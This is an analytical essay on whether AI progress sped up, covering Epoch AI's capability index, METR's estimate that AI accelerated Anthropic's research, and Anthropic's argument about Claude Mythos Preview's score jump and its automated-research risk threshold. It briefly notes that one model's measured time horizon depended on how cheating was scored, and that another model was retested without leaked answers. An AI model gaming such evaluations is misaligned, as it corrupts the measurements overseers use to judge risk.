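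### How a step in September can look like a bend in February

Requiring the two lines to meet can also make the estimated break date too early. If progress jumps to a higher level and then continues at a steeper slope, joined lines can't reproduce the jump, so the fit starts the steeper line before the jump happens.

Epoch AI's separate lines show how large this effect could be. On 12 September 2024, the line for reasoning models stood at 137.3 points and the line for the others at 132.6, a step of 4.7 points. The slopes differ by about 7.8 points a year. Extended backwards, the two lines therefore meet

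4.7/7.8 ≈ 0.6 years

earlier, in early February 2024. Someone who insisted on joined lines could date the bend seven months before the first reasoning model, even if nothing had changed until that model appeared.

One data entry may also have made the ECI break appear earlier. The table used to estimate the April date lists Gemini 1.5 Pro with 132.3 points and a May 2024 release date. Epoch AI's later table lists two versions, the May release with 127.2 points and the September release with 132.7. If the earlier table paired the September version's score with the May release date, it placed a model well above the old trend four months too early.

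These corrections make written reasoning a possible cause of the whole change, but they don't explain why the scores of ordinary models also began rising faster. In Epoch AI's later table, the best score rose by only 0.3 points in the 50 weeks between GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, which came out in February 2024. In the following year, the best score without written reasoning rose by 11 points, to 137.6 for GPT-4.5. Some of those later models may have learned from the output of reasoning models, but the best score was already rising by about 11 points a year between Claude 3 Opus and Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, before any reasoning model was on sale.

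The slow trend for ordinary models depends heavily on GPT-4. It rises 6.4 points a year across all ten models, but 10.8 points a year if GPT-4 is excluded. With that exclusion, reasoning models improve 1.3 times as fast as ordinary models, rather than 2.2 times.

GPT-4's score has a 90% interval from 120.8 to 130.1, but it would have to be about 116 to fall on the line through the other nine, so uncertainty in the score doesn't seem to be enough to explain the difference. Either GPT-4 was unusually capable for its release date, or progress sped up in early 2024 for models that didn't write out their reasoning.

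Reinforcement learning could explain such an early acceleration. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was unusually good at software engineering for its time, and some people suspected that Anthropic had trained it with reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. GRPO, an algorithm for this kind of training, appeared in 2024 and gave other developers a method to copy. Models might have benefited from such training for months before any produced long written reasoning.

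Better training data would also fit the dates. Developers had been cleaning their data more carefully since about 2023 and had increased the share devoted to programming. Outsiders don't know when each company adopted either change, so the dates don't separate the effects of better data from those of reinforcement learning. Most plausibly, one or both improved ordinary models in early 2024, and written reasoning then produced a further jump. But the evidence for the early 2024 improvement comes from only a handful of models.

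### A measure that did not speed up

Progress on WeirdML V2 did not speed up, although most explanations of the acceleration predict that it should have. If models had simply become more capable at a faster rate, they should also have improved faster at writing code for the benchmark's unusual classification tasks. Epoch AI suggests that the set-up explains the difference. A model has five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and developers haven't concentrated their reinforcement learning on that kind of work.

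The lack of acceleration on WeirdML is weak evidence that reinforcement learning on long tasks with tools, and not written reasoning alone, caused the acceleration elsewhere. A reasoning model can think before it submits code to WeirdML, so if written reasoning alone were the cause, we would expect at least some acceleration there. The reinforcement learning might help much less on WeirdML.

Epoch AI notes that the three measures that accelerated consist mostly of programming and mathematics, where a program can mark the answers and reinforcement learning is easy to apply. WeirdML V2 also consists of automatically marked programming tasks, yet it did not accelerate. Automatic marking may make the gains possible, but apparently developers also have to train models for the kind of task being measured.

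Epoch AI has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, though, so its analysis could easily have missed a bend. Suppose such a short series would look straight half the time if the acceleration were general, and nine times in ten if it were limited to the tasks that developers train for. The straight line would then favour the narrower explanation by only 1.8 to 1. A longer series from a field where work is hard to mark, such as legal advice or management, would be more informative, but none of the four measures covers such a field.

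### Signs of another bend in late 2025

Epoch AI's September 2026 update describes reasoning models' progress as linear, at 14 points a year. METR has since reported a further acceleration at Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, scores on Anthropic's version of the ECI have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). The earlier period starts in March 2024, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) explains, so METR is measuring an increase over the pace that followed the 2024 bend.

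This result also depends on the choice of data. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Epoch AI's table shows a similar speed-up for the whole field. The best score rose by about 13 points a year between the records of September 2024 and October 2025, and by about 18 points a year from then until June 2026, or 1.4 times as fast. The scores at both ends of the later period lie well within the scatter around a single line, so Epoch AI's description of the trend as linear is also reasonable.

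METR used internal data to look beyond the trend line, and it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Other researchers can't check that estimate, because METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. It also discloses that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

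Infobae adds METR's cautions that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because its tasks are easy to verify, and that progress between 2023 and 2025 may have been unusually slow. A slow baseline makes normal progress look like an acceleration, much as GPT-4's long lead did in the ECI data.

The next change in pace may be even harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) say in their paper's title that "AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly" and "are getting harder to measure". GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon already depended on how METR scored cheating.

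Much of the evidence for a steeper slope at Anthropic comes from its unreleased models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi notes that the estimate was about 1.7 before METR added the newest internal models. The released models alone would also fit a single step up at Claude Mythos Preview, with the same rate of progress before and after it.

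## The jump at Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic tried to explain this step when it announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. The model's *System Card* (2026), a report on its abilities and risks, describes an upward bend in Anthropic's own capability trend and argues that AI-driven research did not cause it.

### Why the cause mattered

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, its rules for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for AI that automates research. A model crosses this threshold if it could either replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress through automated research, for example by doubling the pace. The company is concerned about a feedback loop in which AI speeds up the development of better AI.

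More staff, better tools or more computing power could also double the pace without starting such a loop. Whether a jump in scores crosses the threshold could therefore depend on its cause.

Anthropic first checks the overall pace of improvement, reasoning that if capabilities aren't improving any faster, AI can't be speeding them up. That inference isn't quite safe, because help from AI could make up for a slowdown elsewhere and keep the pace steady. In its *System Card* (2026) for a later model, Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic says its own use of AI has been "a key factor in maintaining the current rate of progress".

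### Measuring the bend

The Anthropic ECI (AECI) is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. It covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly internal to Anthropic. Only a few benchmarks and models link the public and internal data, so AECI scores aren't comparable with public ECI scores. Most of the benchmarks are also too easy to measure Mythos Preview precisely.

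To find the trend, Anthropic took each model's best setting and kept only the models that set a new company record. It fitted two lines, one on either side of a break point, and divided the later slope by the earlier one. Placing the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn gave ratios between 1.86 and 4.3.

The slope rises from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year if the break is placed at Claude Opus 4.5, and from 15.7 to 67.4 if it is placed at Opus 4.6. Opus 4.6 came out only two months before Mythos Preview, so the steeper line is based on two models. If Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview two months later with the same score, that line would have been about half as steep. The 4.3-fold increase therefore depends heavily on the launch date, and an early version of the model was already in use inside the company on 24 February.

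The distance from the old trend is easier to interpret. Anthropic reportedly gave this distance in the system card for its next model, Opus 4.7. A line through the earlier record-holders rose by 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview was about 5.8 points above it, which is about five months of progress at the old rate.

Anthropic checked the slope ratio by removing families of benchmarks and groups of models. This check would help expose a gain confined to a few related tests, such as one caused by leaked answers. Anthropic also recalculated the index as it would have stood at each earlier release, to see whether every model looks like a break when it is the newest.

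The company says it removed benchmarks and models to confirm the "relative stability" of the ratio, but it acknowledges in its conclusion that the size of the bend varied significantly when the data and method changed. It is most uncertain about the choice of benchmarks, since another reasonable selection could make Mythos Preview look stronger or weaker. An upward bend is better supported than any particular ratio, though the error bars on the model's score are large.

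### The case against AI as the cause

Anthropic gives four reasons, which it calls independent, for concluding that AI had not doubled the pace of progress.

Anthropic's most direct evidence comes from interviews in which the people who made the advances behind the model said they had done so without significant help from the AI of the time. The public can't check this, because Anthropic considers the details too sensitive to publish. It says external reviewers received more information, but its account of their work covers tests of the model's abilities and doesn't report any conclusion from them about what caused the bend.

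If the interviewees are right, AI did not make those advances, but it may still have contributed to the rest of the jump. Anthropic makes its claim only about "the gains we can identify" and doesn't say how many of the 5.8 points they account for, which could be nearly all or only half. The summary at the front of the card omits this limit and attributes the gains as a whole to factors other than AI-accelerated research. Anthropic also uses both "the advance" and "advances", so readers can't tell whether it found one cause or several.

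Interviews also depend on memory, and settling on one cause can distort what people remember, as it seems to have done for Lombrozo's students. Researchers who believe their own idea produced the gain may forget how much routine coding an earlier Claude did for them.

The second reason is that the slope measures past progress, most of which Mythos Preview can't have caused. If AI did cause the bend, it would have been earlier models. This is a good reason not to treat the bend as a measure of what Mythos Preview can do, but it doesn't rule out AI as the cause. It isn't very reassuring either, because if weaker models had doubled the pace, Mythos Preview would presumably speed it up even more.

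Anthropic's third argument is about productivity. Its technical staff estimated that Mythos Preview made them about 4 times as productive as they would be without AI (the geometric mean of their answers). But research also needs computing power to test ideas at scale, so the company estimates that the overall pace of progress would less than double. Doubling it would take a productivity gain of about 40-fold, roughly ten times what staff reported.

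Anthropic doesn't publish the calculation. If progress grows as a fixed power ε of productivity, its figures imply

2 = 40^ε, so ε ≈ 0.19, and 4^0.19 ≈ 1.3.

A fourfold gain in productivity would then make progress 1.3 times as fast. The outside analyst ryan_greenblatt reportedly estimated that the same gain would make progress about 1.75 times as fast. By that estimate, productivity would need to rise 5.6-fold rather than 40-fold to double the pace.

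The survey covers help from Mythos Preview. The models that helped build it were weaker, so the survey results can serve as a rough upper limit on their effect. With the break at Opus 4.5, the slope increased by 13.3 points a year. Speeding up the old pace by a factor of 1.3 would add 4.7 points, about a third of the increase, while a factor of 1.75 would add 11.6, or most of it. With the break at Opus 4.6, neither speedup comes close to explaining the increase. AI may therefore have been a substantial secondary cause even if Anthropic is right that it didn't double the pace.

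Staff may also have overestimated their gains, as METR suspects, according to a statement in Anthropic's card for Mythos 5.1. If they did, the upper limit is lower, which strengthens the company's conclusion.

The fourth reason concerns early claims that Mythos Preview had made major research contributions by itself. Anthropic followed these up and found that the contributions were real but smaller than people had thought, or of a different kind. In some cases the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. Anthropic acknowledges some selection bias, because it concentrated on positive claims. Checking only the most impressive claims about AI will tend to lower estimates of its contribution. A fairer test would also examine some advances credited to people, to see whether AI had done more than they remembered. The claims also date from the weeks after the model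 came into use, so they are little help in explaining how Anthropic built it.

Only the interviews bear directly on what caused the bend. The productivity estimate limits how much AI could have contributed, and the other two arguments are mainly about what Mythos Preview had done or might do next. Anthropic concluded that the model hadn't crossed the threshold mainly because, in everyday use, it did not seem close to replacing research staff, especially senior ones. None of the four arguments was the main basis for that decision. The company was less confident in this conclusion than it had been for any earlier model.

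### Ahead of which trend?

One outside analyst estimated from Anthropic's chart a rise of about 8 points between Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, or roughly six months of progress in two months. The analyst calculated that if progress continued at a similar pace, by the end of 2026 AI would complete tasks that take an expert several years, but thought it more likely that Mythos Preview was an outlier.

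Compared with models from all companies, the jump looks much smaller. *How good is Mythos?*, an analysis from May 2026, uses only public data. It puts Mythos Preview five to seven months ahead of the trend on Anthropic's chart, which includes only Anthropic's models, and one to two months ahead of the trend for the whole field:

| Estimate | Months ahead of trend | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
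| Anthropic's chart, Anthropic models only | 5 to 7 | None given |
| Public ECI, Epoch AI's choice of benchmarks | about 1 | −1 to 3.7 |
| Public ECI, with some benchmarks replaced or added | 2 | 0.3 to 4.5 |
| Anthropic's own score converted to the public scale | 1.6 | −1 to 4 |

The last row starts from Anthropic's own score, so Anthropic's choice of benchmarks can't be the main reason the lead shrinks. Most of the disagreement seems to come from the trend used for comparison. Part of the jump may therefore have been Anthropic catching up with other companies' leading models.

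Comparing Mythos Preview with earlier Claude models helps show whether Anthropic changed something, while comparing it with the whole field helps show whether AI progress in general sped up. Against the whole field, a lead of a month or two could easily be ordinary variation. In cybersecurity, the area that made Mythos Preview famous, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did about as well on every comparable test.

Memorised answers could account for some of the lead. Mythos Preview did especially well on SWE-bench Pro, where it was about three months ahead. According to *How good is Mythos?*, an AI judge that Anthropic used to look for memorisation gave the model's solutions on that benchmark a median memorisation probability of about 42%, compared with 35% on SWE-bench Verified, which has well-known contamination problems. Either the newer SWE-bench Pro had leaked badly or the judge was unreliable. Excluding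 SWE-bench Pro lowers the model's estimated public score by 0.9 points, or about three weeks of progress, so a leak there could explain part of a two-month lead but little of a five-month one.

The analysis dates other models from when anyone could use them, but dates Mythos Preview from its announcement, when only selected partners had access. A later date would reduce its lead.

### The models that followed

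Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after announcing Mythos Preview. Axios' *Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.7, concedes it trails unreleased Mythos* (2026) reported that the company admitted the new model was weaker than Mythos Preview. Opus 4.7 was reportedly about 1.0 point above the old trend, within the error bars, compared with 5.8 points for Mythos Preview. Anthropic confirms in a later card that Opus 4.7 and its successor, Opus 4.8, were both on the trend.

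If all of Anthropic's research had sped up, Opus 4.7 should have benefited too. But this is weak evidence, because much of the work on Opus 4.7 may have come before the advances. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger thezvi prefers another explanation, that Mythos Preview was above the trend because it was larger. On this view, the gap between the two models is roughly the effect of the extra size.

Human research and a larger model could both explain the jump. People may have found a way to train a larger model, or to get more out of one. "Human research" would then describe who produced the gain, and "a larger model" what they changed.

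Later models provide a better test. In the table, Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 are the less restricted versions of Anthropic's models. The company sells the same models with stricter safeguards under the names Fable 5 and Fable 5.1.

| Model and date of card (2026) | AECI | Earlier model's AECI in the same card | Compared with the old trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, 28 May | 155.5 | Mythos Preview, 158.3 | On it |
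| Mythos 5, 9 June | 161.3 | Mythos Preview, 158.9 | Above |
| Opus 5, 24 July | 162.1 | Mythos 5, 161.3 | Above |
| Mythos 5.1, 1 September | 162.0 | Mythos 5, 159.5 | Above |

Anthropic recalculates the whole index for each card, so it is safer to compare scores within a card than between cards. Mythos 5's score, for example, dropped from 161.3 in June to 159.5 in September although the model was the same.

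Mythos Preview and Mythos 5 were above the old trend by similar amounts. In June, Anthropic argued that a compounding acceleration would have put Mythos 5 further above the trend than Mythos Preview, and concluded that progress was continuing at the old rate from a higher level.

The table shows that Mythos 5 scored 2.4 points more than Mythos Preview, and Mythos 5.1 scored 2.5 more than Mythos 5, a total gain of 4.9 points in 21 weeks. At the old rate of 13.6 points a year, the gain would have been 5.5 points. The slopes Anthropic fitted in April predict a gain of about 12 points with the break at Opus 4.5 and about 27 with the break at Opus 4.6.

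The steepest slope clearly didn't last, and the gentler one probably didn't either. But the scores are uncertain, with a 95% interval for Mythos 5.1 that runs from 158.2 to 169.0. Errors that affect all the models alike cancel out in the comparison, but the company used 97 benchmarks for Mythos 5 and only 46 for Mythos 5.1.

In July, Anthropic described the picture as "not conclusive". By September, it was calling the jump "a one-time event" that had raised the whole trend line.

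Opus 5 was the reason for caution in July, as the first Opus model to score above the old trend. Opus 4.8 had been 2.8 points behind Mythos Preview. Adding up the differences within each card puts Opus 5 about 6 points ahead of Opus 4.8 after eight weeks, compared with the 2 points the old rate predicts. This estimate is rough, partly because Anthropic used only 11 benchmarks to score Opus 4.8, but it suggests that the Opus models made a similar jump about three and a half months after Mythos Preview.

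This second jump is hard to explain by size alone. Opus 5 may be larger than earlier Opus models, but Anthropic doesn't disclose their sizes. It may also have learned from a Mythos model's output, since the company's training data includes text generated by other models. Or the advances behind Mythos Preview may have worked in smaller models too, once Anthropic had time to apply them. In the last two cases, a single advance could have produced both jumps. Only Anthropic could test whether the new methods work at that size, by training an Opus model with and without them.

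The cards through September therefore fit a one-off advance better than a lasting change of rate. A single step could also explain most or all of the speed-up that METR found at Anthropic before adding the company's newest internal models. Suppose the old rate never changed and all scores moved up by 5.8 points in April. If releases were evenly spaced over the 11 months to September, a line fitted to their scores would be about 1.7 times as steep as the old trend, or 1.5 times if it had to start from the old line.

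METR tentatively thinks AI caused most of the acceleration, while Anthropic says human researchers produced the step at Mythos Preview. These claims are hard to reconcile if most of what METR measured is that step. Both could be right if the newest internal models mark a separate acceleration that AI did cause, but outsiders can't test those models to find out.

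## Dividing a gain among several causes

METR's estimate that AI produced about 80% of Anthropic's acceleration assumes that one can divide a gain into shares. That is easy when effects add up and hard when they don't. In an invented example, a developer makes two changes to a model, A and B, and tests every combination on one benchmark:

| Changes made | Score |
|---|---|
| Neither | 20% |
| A only | 30% |
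| B only | 30% |
| Both | 70% |

Changes A and B together raise the score by 50 points. If an engineer removes either one from the finished model, the score falls by 40 points, so the two ablations seem to explain 80 points of a 50-point gain. The engineer could instead start from the old model and test each change alone. Each then adds 10 points, which explains only 20 of the 50.

Neither engineer made a mistake. The changes interact, so the pair gains more than the sum of the two separate effects, by

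70 − 30 − 30 + 20 = 30 points.

### Shapley shares

In 1953, the mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed a rule for dividing a team's winnings among its members. Each member's share is the average amount they add on joining, taken over every possible order of joining. Change A adds 10 points if it comes first and 40 if it comes second, so its share is 25. B's share is also 25, and the two shares add up to the whole 50-point gain.

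The division that gives A 25 points is fair in the sense that interchangeable changes get equal shares, a change that never affects the score gets nothing, and the shares add up to the whole gain. But the 25-point share doesn't predict the result of any experiment. A competitor who copies A will gain 10 points without B and 40 points with it. The split of GPT-6 Astra's gain between model and harness had the same problem, since it depended on which of the two changed first.

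The shares also depend on how finely we divide the changes. Suppose B consists of two parts that do nothing unless both are present. If we count the parts separately, there are six orders in which to add the changes instead of two. A's share drops from 25 points to 20, and each part of B gets 15. B as a whole now gets 30 points instead of 25, even though the model is the same.

In this example, each change adds 10 points by itself, and the remaining 30 appear only when both are present, so there is no answer to which change caused the gain. Those 30 points can't be divided between the changes, just as a field's area can't be divided between its length and its width. It is more useful to ask what would happen if one thing changed and everything else stayed the same, as Cursor did when it retested Claude Opus 4.8 without access to leaked answers.

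Some interactions disappear when the gain is measured in other units. If one change cuts an agent's error rate per step from 4% to 2% and another cuts it to 1%, the second adds about twice as many percentage points as the first to the agent's success rate on 100-step tasks, but each halves the error rate. The interaction between A and B remains even when scores are converted to odds. Each change alone multiplies the odds of a correct answer by 1.7. If the two factors multiplied, the model with both changes would score 42%, well short of the actual 70%.

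Calculating Shapley shares exactly requires a score for every combination of changes. Five changes need 32 versions of the model, and ten need 1,024. Nobody trains a large model that many times, so researchers look for patterns among models that already exist.

### Scale, shared progress and "secret sauce"

Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, collected 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used scores on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam benchmark MMLU, and fitted this equation:

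ln(y/(1 − y)) = β₀ + β log C + δ + ν + ε.

The left side is the log-odds of the model's score y, after a correction for guessing. C is the number of operations used to train the model, and β is the amount that a tenfold increase in C adds to the log-odds. The term δ depends only on which of three periods the model came out in, so it represents progress that all developers share. The term ν is specific to the developer, and ε is the remainder for the individual model.

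The estimate of β is 0.79, so ten times the compute takes a model from 50% to about 69%. A bonus of δ raises the score as much as multiplying C by 10^(δ/β), so the other terms can also be expressed as compute. Shared progress adds 0.69 between the first period and the last, which is equivalent to 10^(0.69/0.79), or about 7.5 times the compute. The middle period already had a bonus of 0.70, so by this estimate all of the shared progress came between the first two periods. With only three periods and wide errors, that could be chance.

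Mertens and colleagues then divided up the differences between models. Newer models also tend to be larger, so the amount that compute explains depends on whether it enters the equation before or after the release date. The researchers averaged over the possible orders, following Shapley's rule:

| Source of the differences in score | Share |
|---|---|
| Training compute | 32% |
| Shared progress over time | about 7% |
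| Developer | 13.7% |
| Individual model | 47.4% |

The equation leaves the largest share unexplained. This share includes fine-tuning, specialisation, luck and everything else the researchers didn't measure, and it would also include any leaked answers. Among the ten main developers' models, those at the 90th percentile of this unexplained term use compute 41 times as efficiently as those at the 10th, after allowing for developer and period.

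### Why scale matters more at the frontier

Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the best models' performance to compute. This doesn't contradict the 32%, because the two figures measure different things.

The 32% is a share of the differences among all 809 models. Many of these models are variants of the same base model. On the leaderboard that supplied most of the data, 770 of the models are built on just 211 base models. A variant usually has the same recorded compute as its base model, so compute can't explain why one variant scores higher than another.

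The frontier figures come from two particular models. Llama 2 70B was the best in the first period, with 30.2%, and GPT-4.5 was the best in the last, with 84.6%. GPT-4.5 used about 5,000 times as much compute, which far exceeds the estimated factor of 7.5 for shared progress or 61 for the most efficient developer. The rise breaks down as follows, in log-odds:

| Source | Contribution |
|---|---|
| Training compute | +2.9 |
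| Shared progress | +0.7 |
| Developer | +0.3 |
| Individual model | −1.3 |
| Total (differs slightly because of rounding) | +2.5 |

Compute accounts for more than the whole rise, because GPT-4.5 did worse than other OpenAI models of its size would suggest.

The 80–90% figure is less informative than this table. It is a share of each model's level of performance (77% for Llama 2 and 88% for GPT-4.5), so it depends on where the count of training operations starts. The published coefficients reproduce both percentages if the count starts at about 10¹⁸, but starting at 10²¹ would give 62% and 84%. The contributions to the difference between the two models don't depend on the starting point.

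These figures depend on β, which is uncertain. Its 95% interval runs from roughly 0.4 to 1.2, so compute could have contributed anything from 1.5 to 4.3. Among the larger half of the major developers' models, β is only 0.47, and compute would then explain about 1.7 of the 2.5, or two thirds.

GPT-4.5's compute is also an outside estimate, since OpenAI hasn't published it. When Mertens and colleagues left out all models with compute estimates from that source, the best remaining model was DeepSeek V3, with 73.2%. Compute then accounts for 1.5 of a rise of about 1.8, which is still most of it. (The paper prints a total of 2.5 for this comparison too, but the scores imply 1.8.)

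Nobody in this dataset changed compute while holding everything else fixed. Companies that can afford 5,000 times the compute can also afford better data and more engineers. The equation's developer term accounts for advantages a company had throughout, but not those that grew with its budget. If a company cleaned up its data in the same year it bought more processors, the equation may attribute the gains from both to compute.

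The developer term is just as ambiguous. Microsoft appears to use compute 60 times as efficiently as small developers. Its Phi models are known for their synthetic training data, which may have taught them more per operation or may have resembled the test, MMLU-Pro. The equation can't distinguish between these explanations. The researchers also excluded reasoning models, so their results can't separate the several changes that arrived together under that label.

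### Whether many small innovations add up

An experiment avoids some of these problems. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, co-written by Neil Thompson from the previous study, started from an unexplained gain in efficiency. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) had estimated from historical data that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. By that estimate, a model from 2023 would need 1/22,000 of the compute to predict text as well as one built with the methods of 2012. It was unclear whether a few innovations or a great many produced this gain.

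Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, took a small modern transformer with 3.6 million parameters and replaced one component at a time with an older version. They measured how much more compute the model then needed to reach the same loss:

- The modern way of keeping values inside the network in a stable range, applied before each layer instead of after it, saved a factor of 1.87.
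- A newer way of marking the position of each token saved a factor of 1.44.
- A newer activation function, the simple formula that each artificial neuron applies to its input, saved a factor of 1.17.
- The choice of schedule for the learning rate made a difference of less than 5%.

They also trained a "retro" transformer with the older versions of all four, and compared the modern one with an LSTM, the type of network that dominated before transformers. Efficiency gains should multiply if they are independent, but these didn't:

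| Comparison | Separate gains multiplied | Gain measured together |
|---|---|---|
| Retro to modern transformer | 3.55 times | 1.33 times |
| LSTM to modern transformer | 21.7 times | 7.9 times |

Taken together, the separate ablations overstate the total gain, as they did for the first engineer in the invented example. Gundlach and colleagues compare such an ablation to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it might run worse than it did in the Model T. The parts of a modern transformer suit each other, so replacing one lowers performance by more than that part contributes on its own.

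The size of the exaggeration depends on the method. The combined gains in the table come from curves fitted to models of several sizes. Comparing individual training runs instead gives a combined gain of 2.7 times for the four changes, which is much closer to 3.55.

Either way, the small innovations fall far short of 22,000. Even with published estimates for better data, better tokenizers and mixture-of-experts models (which use only part of the network for each token), the total at this scale is about 76, which leaves a factor of 290 unexplained.

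### Two changes that grow with scale

Gundlach and colleagues found most of the missing factor by training the networks at different sizes. For each type, the loss above an unavoidable minimum of 1.9 followed a power law in compute. The exponent was −0.093 for the modern transformer and −0.067 for the LSTM, so the transformer's loss falls faster as compute grows. To match a transformer trained with compute C, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to

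C^(0.093/0.067) ≈ C^1.39.

The transformer's advantage is therefore proportional to C^0.39 and grows about 2.4-fold with each tenfold increase in compute. The retro transformer's exponent was −0.089, close to the modern transformer's, so the four later changes provide about the same advantage at any size.

The second change corrected the advice on how to divide a training budget between model size and data. Under the 2020 guidance, known as Kaplan scaling, most of any increase went into a larger model. In 2022, researchers working on the Chinchilla model showed that the amount of data should grow as fast as model size. The error wasted little compute at first and more as budgets grew. Gundlach and colleagues calculated this effect from published formulas instead of measuring it, and assumed that developers had followed the old advice.

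At the compute levels of 2023, their estimates multiply to

352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400,

where 352 is the switch from LSTMs to transformers, 3.7 is the corrected budget and 2.6 is everything else. (The paper gives 3,360.) On a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up, the transformer accounts for 72% and the two large changes together for 88%. On an ordinary scale the shares would not add up. Without the 2.6, the total would drop by about 60%, and without the other two it would drop by more than 99%.

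That leaves a factor of 6.5 between their total and 22,000. *Algorithmic progress in language models* had attributed much less to the transformer, a factor of 7, or about 20% of the total on the same logarithmic scale. It had estimated one factor for all sizes, but acknowledged that transformers might also have made it easier to use more compute.

The transformer's value depends on compute, so this is another interaction. On a small compute budget, its advantage over the LSTM is about 8-fold, and it grew to several hundred-fold only because developers also bought far more processors. Crediting the field's progress to one architecture or to ever more compute therefore describes the same gain.

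Developers usually test a new idea with ablations on small models, which cost less to train. If the idea's benefit grows with scale, it may look unremarkable in those tests and then produce a jump in the final model. An investigator who repeats the ablation on a small model could wrongly conclude that the most important change contributed little.

### Replies

The total depends on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the LSTM experiments used less than 10¹⁷ operations, while the conclusions of the paper's first version reached up to 10²³. In the milder of two versions of the paper's sensitivity test, making the gap between the two exponents 25% smaller or larger than measured changes the total from 3,360 to 485 or 35,860. An earlier version of the paper gave a total of 6,930. The two large changes still account for most of the gain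 in these tests, so that finding is more robust than the total.

Epoch AI also suspects that better data produced a large part of the progress, and the experiments barely address that possibility. Models have recently improved without much growth in training compute, which is hard to explain with innovations that need scale. The 22,000 figure is also uncertain. The economist Parker Whitfill has objected that such estimates treat all developers as equally efficient at any given time, and correcting for this could make the estimated progress up to nine times slower. Recovering most of the 22,000 is therefore weaker confirmation than it seems.

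*Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, argues that Gundlach and colleagues' paper understates the role of scale. Gundlach and colleagues count mixture-of-experts as a constant factor of 2. Forethought cites two other studies in which the advantage of mixture-of-experts grows with compute. The estimates are 7 times at 10²² operations and 20 times at 10²⁰. These estimates don't agree with each other, but both are well above 2.

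The online essay *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* uses a thought experiment to show how one old change can look like steady innovation. Suppose developers switch to transformers in 2018 and then invent nothing for seven years, but keep buying more compute. If the transformer's advantage grows tenfold over that time, the usual measurement will show a tenfold improvement in algorithms between 2018 and 2025. Gundlach and colleagues make the same point with a series of ever larger mixture-of-experts models, which improves by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs but not at all relative to ordinary transformers.

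The essay also divides up a real gain. In 2019, OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2. Nanochat, a recent small model, matches it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for $73, about 600 times less. The essay's suggested split is

6 (cheaper hardware) × 5 (better algorithms) × 2.5 (software tuned to the hardware) × 8 (better data) = 600.

No single factor dominates, so this would be a many-cause explanation. But the author, who admits to no experience training language models, offers the numbers only as a plausible fit. Many other sets of four factors multiply to 600. Retraining nanochat on data like GPT-2's would directly measure one of the four factors.

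### Why scores on different benchmarks rise together

Poolside's engineers suspected a fault because scores had jumped on only one family of benchmarks. It does not follow that a jump on many benchmarks at once must have a single underlying cause.

Scores on different benchmarks are correlated. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* applies principal component analysis to the data behind the ECI. This method finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores that captures as much of the variation between models as possible, then a second sum that captures as much as possible of the rest, and so on. The first component accounts for about half of the variation. All of its published weights are positive, and most are similar in size, from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest level of FrontierMath. It is a general factor because a model that scores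 high on it tends to do well on all the benchmarks.

The second component is much smaller and barely distinguishable from noise. It has positive weights for tasks where a model operates a computer or works as an agent, and negative weights for understanding video and for very hard mathematics. The five highest-scoring models are all Claude models and the five lowest-scoring are all from OpenAI, hence the name "Claudiness". Ho and colleagues found a similar pattern in the errors of their one-number scale. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on a test involving images.

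Many models in the first analysis had no score on some benchmarks, and Epoch AI filled the gaps with values from models that had similar scores elsewhere. This may make the benchmarks look more correlated than they are. But the general factor is too large for the filled-in values to explain fully, and earlier studies with fewer benchmarks also found one.

### One ability or many overlapping ones

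Psychologists found the same pattern in schoolchildren. In 1904, Charles Spearman noticed that children who did well in one subject tended to do well in others, and proposed that a single general ability contributes to all of them. In 1916, Godfrey Thomson used dice throws to show that the same correlations could arise without any general ability if each test draws on many small, independent abilities and different tests share some of them.

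Suppose first that Spearman is right, and that half of the variation in each test comes from general ability and the other half from something specific to that test. The correlation between any two tests is then 0.5.

Now suppose that Thomson is right. There are 100 independent abilities, and each test adds up a random 50 of them. Two tests have about 25 in common, so the correlation between them is

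25/√(50 × 50) = 0.5.

The two theories also predict the same correlation when tests differ. If one test uses 80 of the abilities and another uses 20, they share about 16, and the correlation is 16/√(80 × 20) = 0.4. Spearman's theory gives the same correlation if general ability accounts for 80% of the variation in the first test and 20% in the second, because √(0.8 × 0.2) = 0.4. If every pair among 20 tests has a correlation of 0.5, the first principal component accounts for 52.5% of the variation under either theory, which is close to what Epoch AI found.

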